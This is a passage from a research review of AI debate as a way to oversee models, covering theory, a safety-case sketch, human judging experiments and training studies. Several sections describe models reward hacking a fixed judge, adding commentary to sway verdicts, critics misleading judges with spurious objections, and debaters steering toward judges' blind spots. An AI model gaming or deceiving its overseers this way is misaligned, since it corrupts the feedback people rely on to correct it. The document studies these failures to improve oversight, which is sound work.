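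In general, if both models have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to a share ε of errors. The judge's errors then do no harm if they are rare enough, but Alice can't successfully defend some true claims. For example, she would be unable to show that a contract is acceptable if that requires every clause to be sound. Protocols that require stable arguments have the same limitation. Irving is less sure what happens when the models have limited computing power, because Bob could then overrule only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

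### A small share of which questions?

The assumption that people are rarely wrong depends on which questions they face. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally get from those that trained debaters put to them. In the prime example, the judge is wrong about one number in a million when numbers are picked at random. But once the debaters have learned to steer every debate to 91, the judge is wrong about the last question every time.

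Researchers can watch the debaters play to find out which questions they ask, but must still assume that people answer those questions well. The questions may also change as training continues, so an error rate measured at one stage can soon be out of date.

Using ordinary questions to set Bob's allowance creates a different problem. In the comments, Wei Dai considered a debate about whether one particular computer program ever stops running. The questions that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them and leave Alice almost no way to win. He could do the same in a debate about a single contract if his limit were a share of all the questions that people ever answer. Dai asked whether Bob chooses which questions to overrule after seeing the question under debate, and in the detailed version of the protocol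 he does.

That version has to solve a practical problem, because the list of questions Bob wants to overrule could be far too long to write down. Irving adapts cross-examination to avoid this:

1. After Bob sees the question, the trainers save a copy of him, called Cliff.
2. Whenever anyone wants to know whether a question is on Bob's list, they ask Cliff. They reset him each time, so he can't adjust his answers to what has happened since.
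3. The trainers put a random sample of questions to Cliff to check that he doesn't overrule too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can decide the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building up Cliff's choices as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how to do this when different parts of an argument use the same question.

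It is also unclear how large ε should be. Dai objected that experiments can't measure it for questions where nobody knows the right answer. Irving replied that on some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time could give better answers to compare against. Failing that, he would raise ε until the models stopped making progress on their task and then lower it a little. He acknowledged that this sets ε by what keeps the method competitive, not by what is safe.

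### True evidence that leans one way

Holland and colleagues point out that a judge can also reach the right verdict but form a biased view of something else. In their example, two models debate whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and Alice can prove it with several kinds of evidence. She picks the evidence that also hints that poor maintenance caused the damage, though the debate isn't about the cause. Bob can't expose a false statement because she made none, and the judge has no reason to look for one.

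In their mathematical version, Alice shifts every estimate of people's answers slightly up or down, depending on the hidden point she wants to convey. In the least sensitive case they consider, she can shift each estimate by up to about 0.04 percentage points with almost no effect on her chance of winning.

Hints that small would take something like millions of steps to add up to much, so this method would achieve little in a short debate. Real debaters have far more freedom in choosing words and examples than Alice has in shading a number. But the theorem measures how much the debate reveals about the hidden point, and doesn't show that it gives anyone a false belief. We would need experiments to find out whether a debater could reliably mislead people this way.

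Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent estimates as well as single ones. Small errors in the same direction show up in an average, whereas honest errors mostly cancel. A bias of 0.04 points would be detectable over a window of 256 steps. Under this rule, an honest Alice still wins a true case at least 60% of the time, while an Alice with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The rule requires more human judgement because the judge has to find out what people think about every step in the window, and detecting smaller biases takes longer windows.

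### Would a jury do better?

Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI has proposed replacing the single judge with a jury. In the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) calls juries a partial remedy. They help when the jurors' errors are fairly unrelated, but a vote can amplify an error that the jurors share.

The arithmetic behind both effects comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), such theorems show that groups decide well "in suitable circumstances". The table gives the chance that a majority is right when jurors vote independently.

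| Jurors | Each juror right 60% of the time | Each juror right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A group of people might be right about 90% of questions and still have a few on which each of them is more likely to be wrong than right. A large jury is almost certain to be wrong on those questions, and a debater who knows which questions they are will steer the debate towards them.

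If jurors' blind spots were unrelated, a majority would rarely be blind to the same question. Suppose each juror has a blind spot on 1% of questions. With three jurors, a majority would be blind to about 0.03% of questions, and with eleven, to fewer than one in a billion. But people who went to similar schools, read the same news or work in the same profession tend to have some of the same blind spots.

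Even a moderate overlap in jurors' errors quickly limits what extra jurors add. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula implying that if the correlation between any two jurors' errors is 0.2, then 12 jurors are equivalent to about four independent ones, and no number of jurors is equivalent to more than five. In that paper's tests with language models as judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes. A panel whose members made different mistakes might do better, but choosing one requires knowing in advance which mistakes each member will make.

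Diversity is therefore the main goal in choosing a jury. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata call for solutions to the problem. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they concluded that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. That paper also reports an experiment in which weighted votes raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

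Jurors could also talk to each other. A single juror who knows that 7 × 13 is 91 would be outvoted by jurors who think 91 is prime, but might convince them in a discussion. When nobody can offer such a simple proof, discussion could just as easily spread the majority's mistake. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists discussion among raters as an open question, along with giving more weight to confident answers, though confidence would be a poor guide when a judge is sure that 91 is prime.

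### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In UK AISI's sketch of one, Buhl and colleagues consider a model trained through debate that does AI research for a company in a sealed-off data centre. One of their assumptions is "good human input", meaning that judges' answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions judges actually get. Random errors should average out during training, so the concern is systematic error.

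The assumption covers the people and also the model that learns to imitate their verdicts.

| What must be true | Evidence that could support it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| People have limited systematic error on questions with known answers, such as maths | Trial debates, comparing verdicts with the answers | This may not carry over to other questions |
| People have limited systematic error on questions nobody can check | Trial debates, checking that verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases | People may have biases that nobody knows about |
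| The model that imitates the judges has limited systematic error | Tests showing that it isn't capable enough to misrepresent people's judgement deliberately | This may stop being true as judge models improve |

Buhl and colleagues add that nobody knows how much systematic error is too much. The prime-number example suggests that the trials also need debaters who are good at beating these particular judges. Untrained debaters would probably never bring up 91, so the judge would get a nearly perfect score.

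There is little evidence about how people make these judgements. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the cognitive and social side of the judgements used in AI training remains "strikingly under-examined". Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of their case. They limit the model to factual and conceptual research questions, where they expect less moral and emotional bias, though people will still make errors of reasoning. They also hope for better tools for judges, and for protocols that let debaters block questions people tend to get wrong, as Irving's protocol does.

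Buhl and colleagues' safety case doesn't require perfect judges. Because nobody can tell where the remaining errors are, they assume that each one has the worst possible result, as if the model had planned it. They limit the harm a few errors can do by having the model work for about 12 hours and send out a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. To sabotage the research, the model would need to take several bad actions in one run, and a low enough error rate makes that unlikely.

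The company would use the paper only if it passed every one of several debates. This protects well against a false claim that gets through by luck, but does little against one in a judge's blind spot, since a judge who believes that 91 is prime will believe it in every debate. Buhl and colleagues accept that a false paper could still get through if the judges missed the error very consistently, but argue that the model couldn't produce such a paper. Their argument applies only where serious harm takes many bad actions, whereas in more dangerous uses one well-placed error could be enough.

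## Do people judge better after a debate than after one side's case?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed testing debate with people, because language models were still too weak to hold a debate worth judging. Two people would debate, one of them defending a wrong answer, and a third who didn't know the answer would pick the winner.

Later experiments largely followed the conditions Irving and Askell set out. The experimenters must know the right answer, the wrong answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least a few facts. Irving and Askell also wanted skilled debaters. Among beginners, the honest side might win only because nobody had learned to lie well, and that result would reveal little about a model trained to win.

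The informal trials had early problems. In the game about a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge could expose the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details that fast, though a model might not. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake, so in the next debate a judge could ask questions throughout.

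### Short debates didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had two possible answers, and hired writers had argued for both and picked quotations to support them. The workers had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments didn't help.

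The two sides hadn't replied to each other in the first experiment, so the team added replies in a second. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. When they saw only the story and quotations, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference wasn't significant, and it almost disappeared when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

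This was a demanding comparison because even the judges who saw no arguments had the quotations that each side had chosen, and choosing evidence is much of a debater's job. They could also look things up in the story. The arguments didn't help judges beyond what the quotations and the story already provided.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but didn't let the judge read the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

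Judges were right after 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. The debates were also about a third shorter. The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't fully controlled because the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates.

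Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was less convincing when it defended the wrong answer, and judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

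*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer result with stronger models. The debater, GPT-4 Turbo, drafted each argument 16 times, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive draft. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Debates and consultancies had the same total word limit, so the debate judges didn't have more to read.

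Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This surprised the researchers and differs from Irving and Askell's experience. If the result holds up, it would be convenient, because people could judge finished transcripts in their own time.

### Why hidden information favours debate

A judge who can't see the story usually starts with no opinion about the answer, so almost any reliable information is useful. In the debates and consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, 91% of judges began between 45% and 55% sure of an answer. The missing information was also easy to understand. A judge can see what the right sentence from a science fiction story means, whereas a single sentence from a physics paper might not help them at all.

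A dishonest consultant can mislead a judge who hasn't read the story by leaving out the crucial passage. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that passage. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the most common problem (46%) was that the honest debater had missed or misused good evidence, which a better debater might not do.

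Khan and colleagues expect that without genuine quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. They also point out that a strong model may know things it can't prove by quoting a source.

Comparing debate with consultancy also makes debate look better, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design and real models are usually right much more often. In the same study, a language model that could read the stories got 92.5% of similar questions right, so a person who accepted that model's answers would have done better than the people who judged debates. Debate could still be useful, since it is meant to help when nobody knows whether the model's own answer is honest. But an experiment in which debate beats consultancy doesn't show that debate beats trusting a good model.

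### Debates with no hidden text

The largest recent experiment did not use a hidden story. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In the debate conditions, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words.

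One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then gave up. The copy defending the false statement argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who has never heard of Concorde could easily find that convincing.

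In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate (41.3%) and 53 were right afterwards (57.6%). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. In the consultancy condition, 41 of 80 people were right beforehand (51.3%) and 39 afterwards (48.8%).

The consultant changed more minds than the debaters did. Of the 34 people who switched after a consultancy, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, which is about what one would expect if people tend to believe a persuasive adviser whether or not it is right. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after a consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate.

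The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups ended only nine points apart, which could be chance with so few people. Two other groups also read debates before going on to discuss them. With these groups included, 48% of 324 people were right before the debate and 59% were right afterwards. This gain of about ten points is smaller, but it is based on more people, and the final figure is clearly better than guessing.

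### People who start with the wrong idea

Carro and colleagues first asked everyone a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who answered wrongly tended to start out leaning toward the false specific statement, because their general belief made it seem more likely.

| General belief | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
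|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| False | 45 | 20% | 44% |

The people who were most wrong improved the most, although neither group's change is statistically significant on its own. More than half of those with the false belief were still wrong after the debate, and this group's accuracy stayed below 50% in every version of the experiment. Most people have no stake in whether supersonic aircraft exist, and an opinion they cared about would presumably be harder to change.

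Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim and cited sources, or one copy argued for an assigned side.

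Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, where people heard only one side's case. Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. Consultancy also helped the sceptics, and debate's advantage of about five points over consultancy in that group could be due to chance. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63% to 56%.

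The consultancy results also show how persuasive a single adviser can be. When judges started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% ended up right. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% stayed right.

This is encouraging, but it isn't a strong test of whether debate can overcome a shared blind spot. The sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else before the debates (62% against 64%), so their general views weren't leading them to many wrong answers on these claims. The questions about supersonic aircraft and fusion were a better test, because people with the false belief started at 20%. Each of the 68 judges also took part in several sessions, so the 448 debates aren't fully independent evidence.

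### Do groups of judges do better?

Carro and colleagues also sorted people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. With each vote counted equally, the majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the share of groups that were right rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

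Most of the groups' advantage over single judges is what majority voting alone would produce. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence made two more of the 72 groups right, too few to show that it helps. The researchers formed the groups after collecting the answers, so the members never voted together.

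In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion didn't make them more accurate (they were right 63.0% of the time before it and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Consultancy had a similar but stronger effect, making people more confident without making them more accurate.

### When one side argues unfairly

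The debaters in these experiments argued for the side they were given, but nobody had trained them to exploit the judges' weaknesses. Liu and colleagues tested debates in which one side does try to. Their 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story they hadn't seen. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, both sides drew on the facts of the story, and one side also used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon.

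Overall, judgments shifted 8.6 points towards the side using tricks, with a margin of error from about 3 to 14 points. The tricks helped both the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent person. The four types of trick had estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but each type had too few judges for its effect to be significant alone. The researchers kept only debates that showed some sign of swaying a model judge, so an ordinary debate might contain weaker tricks.

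Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was using a trick, and 48% of them voted for that side, compared with 63% of everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already voted against a side may have been readier to call it biased. The difference therefore doesn't show that teaching judges to spot tricks would protect them.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories, because it used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The truthful side may have gone first in the two easier ones.

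People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Perhaps judges would do better if told to look for physical evidence. The physical evidence may also just have been clearer in some stories than in others.

### Comparing the results

The two experiments from October 2026 measured different things, so their seemingly opposite results can both hold. Debate can improve people's judgement on average and still leave them open to manipulation. Carro and colleagues asked the same people the same question before and after a debate to measure how reading it changed their answers. Liu and colleagues compared people who read different versions of a debate to measure how much the style of argument matters when the underlying facts are the same. They didn't ask for a verdict before the debate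 or test advice from only one adviser, so their result can't show whether debate helped or hurt.

People who read a debate on science and technology were right about 59% of the time. But if only the side with the wrong answer used tricks, and the 8.6-point shift found with detective stories also applied here, they would be right about half the time, no better than guessing.

This might not happen in training, where both debaters are normally copies of the same model. Each would learn the same tricks, so the advantages could roughly cancel out, unless some tricks worked better for false claims than for true ones. Liu and colleagues gave the tricks to one side at a time, so they couldn't test what happens when both sides use them.

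Judges made many mistakes after debates in all of the experiments, and how many varied a great deal.

| Experiment | Evidence the judge saw | Right without help | Right after one side's case | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | The story, briefly, and quotations | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Genuine quotations | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
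| Khan and colleagues | Genuine quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | Only the debaters' arguments | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

For Parrish and colleagues, the "without help" figure is for judges who had the story and quotations but no arguments. In the last two rows, it is the range of the groups' scores before they read anything.

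Judges did best where they had quotations they could rely on and worst where they had only the debaters' word. The theory would predict this, since a debate has to end in something the judge can check. But the experiments also used different questions, models and people, so the table can't show that the quotations caused the difference.

A debate that ends in a vague disagreement between two experts may be more like the case in the bottom row than the cases above it. Many questions people would want to ask an advanced model, such as whether a safety argument is sound, probably belong in that row too.

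### Is 58% accuracy enough to train on?

Approval from a judge who is right 58% of the time is not enough reason to accept an important answer. The same judge can still be useful in training, which combines thousands of verdicts. If the honest debater wins 58% of debates, honesty earns more reward on average than dishonesty.

An average accuracy of 58% can hide large differences between questions. If judges are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 36% of the time on the other half, they still average 58%, but training on their verdicts would teach the model to tell the truth on the first half and defend falsehoods on the second.

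After a debate, people with a true general belief were right 70% of the time, and people with a false one were right 44% of the time. These results suggest that in a mixed group of judges, the honest debater would win more often than not if more than about 22% of them held the true belief. Based on people's answers before the debate, the threshold would have been about 72%.

These percentages come from fewer than 50 people in each group, so they could be quite inaccurate, but this is probably the best argument for debate in the human experiments. It suggests that a truthful minority of judges could be enough for the true answer to win, instead of the large majority needed previously. The false answer could still win on a question that nearly everyone gets wrong.

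Trainers could also use only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. When Khan and colleagues dropped verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% of verdicts remained, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. In Carro and colleagues' study, which had no hidden story, judges who were at least 85% confident were right only 75% of the time, and only 28% of verdicts met that standard. A model trained on those verdicts alone would get wrong feedback a quarter of the time and no feedback on the questions people found hardest to judge.

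## Does debate stop a model from learning to fool its judge?

People judged more accurately after reading a debate, but hardly anyone had trained the debaters to win those people's approval. Training is a harder test because the judge has to stay reliable while a model learns from the verdicts which wrong answers the judge accepts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran this test at Google DeepMind with an AI model as the judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well.

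In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they didn't use human judges because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), which nobody can read fast enough to provide rewards during training. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the rules.

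### How far a judge can slip without a critic

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on grade-school maths. Another model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller trained model (0.5 billion parameters) over 150 training steps, with judges of three sizes from the same family.

| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
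|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge held up best, but its early error rate was still a poor guide to its later one. With a fixed standard for acceptance, it accepted 16% of the model's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training. It accepted one solution from the larger model in which every step was right except the last sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

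When Wang rewarded the models for right answers instead, the larger one improved by about five percentage points. The smaller one stayed at about 33% accuracy, with no clear improvement, so the judge wasn't the reason it failed to improve. But training against the judge did cause its accuracy to fall to 9%.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that enough training will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

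### Adding a critic

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers had already trained models to debate, which made a model judge more accurate. But they assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, so the training could make a model better at arguing but couldn't teach it to choose true answers.

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

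- **A.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- **AB.** Bob reads Alice's solution and writes a critique before the judge decides.
- **ABA.** Alice also replies to Bob's critique.
- **True answers.** A program checks Alice's final answer against the correct one, with no judge.

The judge gives eight separate verdicts each time. Alice's reward is the share that favour her, and the two players' rewards add up to 1, so if six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. A single model learns both roles, but after training its developers would use only Alice's first solution.

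When Alice was trained alone, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. She increasingly added commentary meant to influence the verdict, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all of her solutions contained it. The judge also checked less carefully, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob's critiques, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

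| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A (no critic) | 72.6% |
| AB (critic) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on true answers, but this was a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence. They also had only one training run with true answers.

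The more useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse after its 72.6% peak. The researchers could find that peak because they had the correct answers. On a task where nobody has the answers, a developer would see only the rising reward and could easily train far past the best point.

### Stopping the critic from fooling the judge

In early runs, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long text. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising Bob for going over. All three limits worked about equally well.

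Kenton and colleagues think the critic, Bob, will probably learn to exploit the judge unless debate training restricts him. He has an advantage because he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will survive whatever he says. A word limit would restrict him, but it would also prevent him from explaining a subtle error properly, so it could weaken debate on the problems where a judge most needs help.

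The limit didn't make Bob honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. He behaved this way whether the researchers told him to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. His reward increased only when the judge ruled against Alice, so he learned to argue against her.

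Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues for a client, guilty or not, and they care about the quality of Alice's first answer, not Bob's honesty. However, Alice and Bob are the same model, so rewarding Bob for exaggerating might also affect the model that people later use. The experiment measured only whether Alice's answers were right, so it can't rule this out.

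Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. It was least reliable when it saw only Alice's solution, more reliable when it also saw Bob's critique, and most reliable when Alice could reply to Bob. With the reply, Alice was almost as accurate as she was with the stronger judge and only a critique. The reply didn't make the debate more honest, as both debaters still bluffed and exaggerated. It didn't help the stronger judge.

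The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak because right answers still earned more reward. They call this a fairly mild test. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

### What maths problems can show about debate

The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. Flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer, so even if Bob found a faulty step, the judge might still have to solve the problem. The debate therefore didn't always narrow the judge's task to one small question.

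In another way, maths probably makes debate look more effective than it would be on other tasks, as it did with human checking of AI-written proofs. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on tasks that involve value judgements or have no clear right answer.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Another team's experiment in 2026 also used maths problems and a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The judge then rejected more and more correct solutions.

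The solver still improved because training depends on which answers earn more reward, not on whether the judge approves most right answers. Suppose a judge initially accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and an aggressive critic reduces these figures to 30% and 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution is six times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so the solver has a reason to get the answer right. Debate would fail if the critic's tricks worked equally well against right and wrong solutions.

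The set-ups differed in several ways:

- **Problems.** The other team used an easier set, on which its model was already close to the best it could do, both as a solver and as a judge.
- **Reasoning.** Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited how long its model could reason. Their own model had room to improve at solving and at criticising.
- **Critiques.** The other team didn't use the strict word limits that stopped Bob from dominating at Google DeepMind.
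- **Scale.** Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and trained all of their parameters.

The other team also reported only one run of each set-up, so chance could explain some of the difference. Still, both teams saw critics mislead the judge and the solver's answers improve. They differ mainly on whether the judge can stay reliable, and Google DeepMind kept its judge reliable only by restricting the critic.

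### Does the critic need training too?

Debate is supposed to work because both sides get better together. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this by choosing among a model's answers instead of training it, which takes less compute. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, about 52,500 pieces of text in total. They could simulate more training by drawing a larger sample and picking the solutions the judge scored highest.

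On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to convince the judge but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but picking the most effective critiques over ordinary ones made almost no difference. If this holds in training, developers could leave the critic as it is and train only the solver, which would be simpler and wouldn't reward any model for misleading a judge.

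By contrast, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, and they concluded that Bob had to learn alongside Alice. Neither result is conclusive. Arcadia's main analysis covered only 28 questions, and its judge had to answer in a single word without reasoning first. Google DeepMind's tests of a fixed critic were preliminary.

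Long training may also find weaknesses that selection can't. Choosing the best of 20 solutions to one problem can reveal a trick that works on that problem, but the model doesn't learn to use it elsewhere. In the Google DeepMind experiments, learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge makes much the same mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic with weaknesses could fail in the same way, and Arcadia's method wouldn't show it.

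### When a critic helps the judge

A critic can help only if it knows something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without any training. A strong model proposed an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. They compared this setup with a form of consultancy in which one model argued for whatever answer it had chosen.

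The experiment covered five combinations of models and subjects. In three, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong ones. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

The critic helped when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when reading the answer alone. Every strong model was better at checking answers than at finding them, but criticism from two of them didn't help because their judges were already about as good at checking as they were.

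The judge also had to test what the critic said. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, summarising the critic's view instead. Both requirements were met in the three successful cases and neither was met in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether a judge could benefit from meeting only one.

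The researchers later added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Debate then beat consultancy in five of eight cases, but one of these wins is doubtful. In that case the judge scored 0.75 with debate, 0.68 with consultancy, and 0.75 when it saw only the proposed solution. The consultant's arguments had lowered the judge's score, and debate had not raised it.

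Elasky and colleagues also say that much of the benefit probably came from judges "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. One judge was right about 88% of the answers in question when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop. But a judge that mostly copies the critic is only as trustworthy as the critic, and these critics were free to agree with a right answer, while a critic trained to win has a reason to object to it.

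A critic may also know the truth but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic, Bob, with access to the correct verdicts, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict.

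### Debate can make model judges worse

Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same kind of debates on science and technology that had improved people's verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports mixed results for the models.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
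| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72% | 48% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The two other small open models that Carro and colleagues tested also did worse after debates. These judges started with more right answers than the human participants, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. The results therefore don't show that people are better judges in general.

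The researchers also instructed judges to hold a false general belief about a topic. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. An instructed belief may differ from one that a person has held for years, and models may follow the instruction even when the debate gives them good reason not to.

Using several judges helped only when the judges were different models. In groups of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority who had the right answer gave it up 17% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer corrected it 9% of the time. In groups of seven drawn from several models, the figures were 11% and 28%. Larger groups weren't significantly more accurate than groups of three.

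### Narrowing a disagreement together

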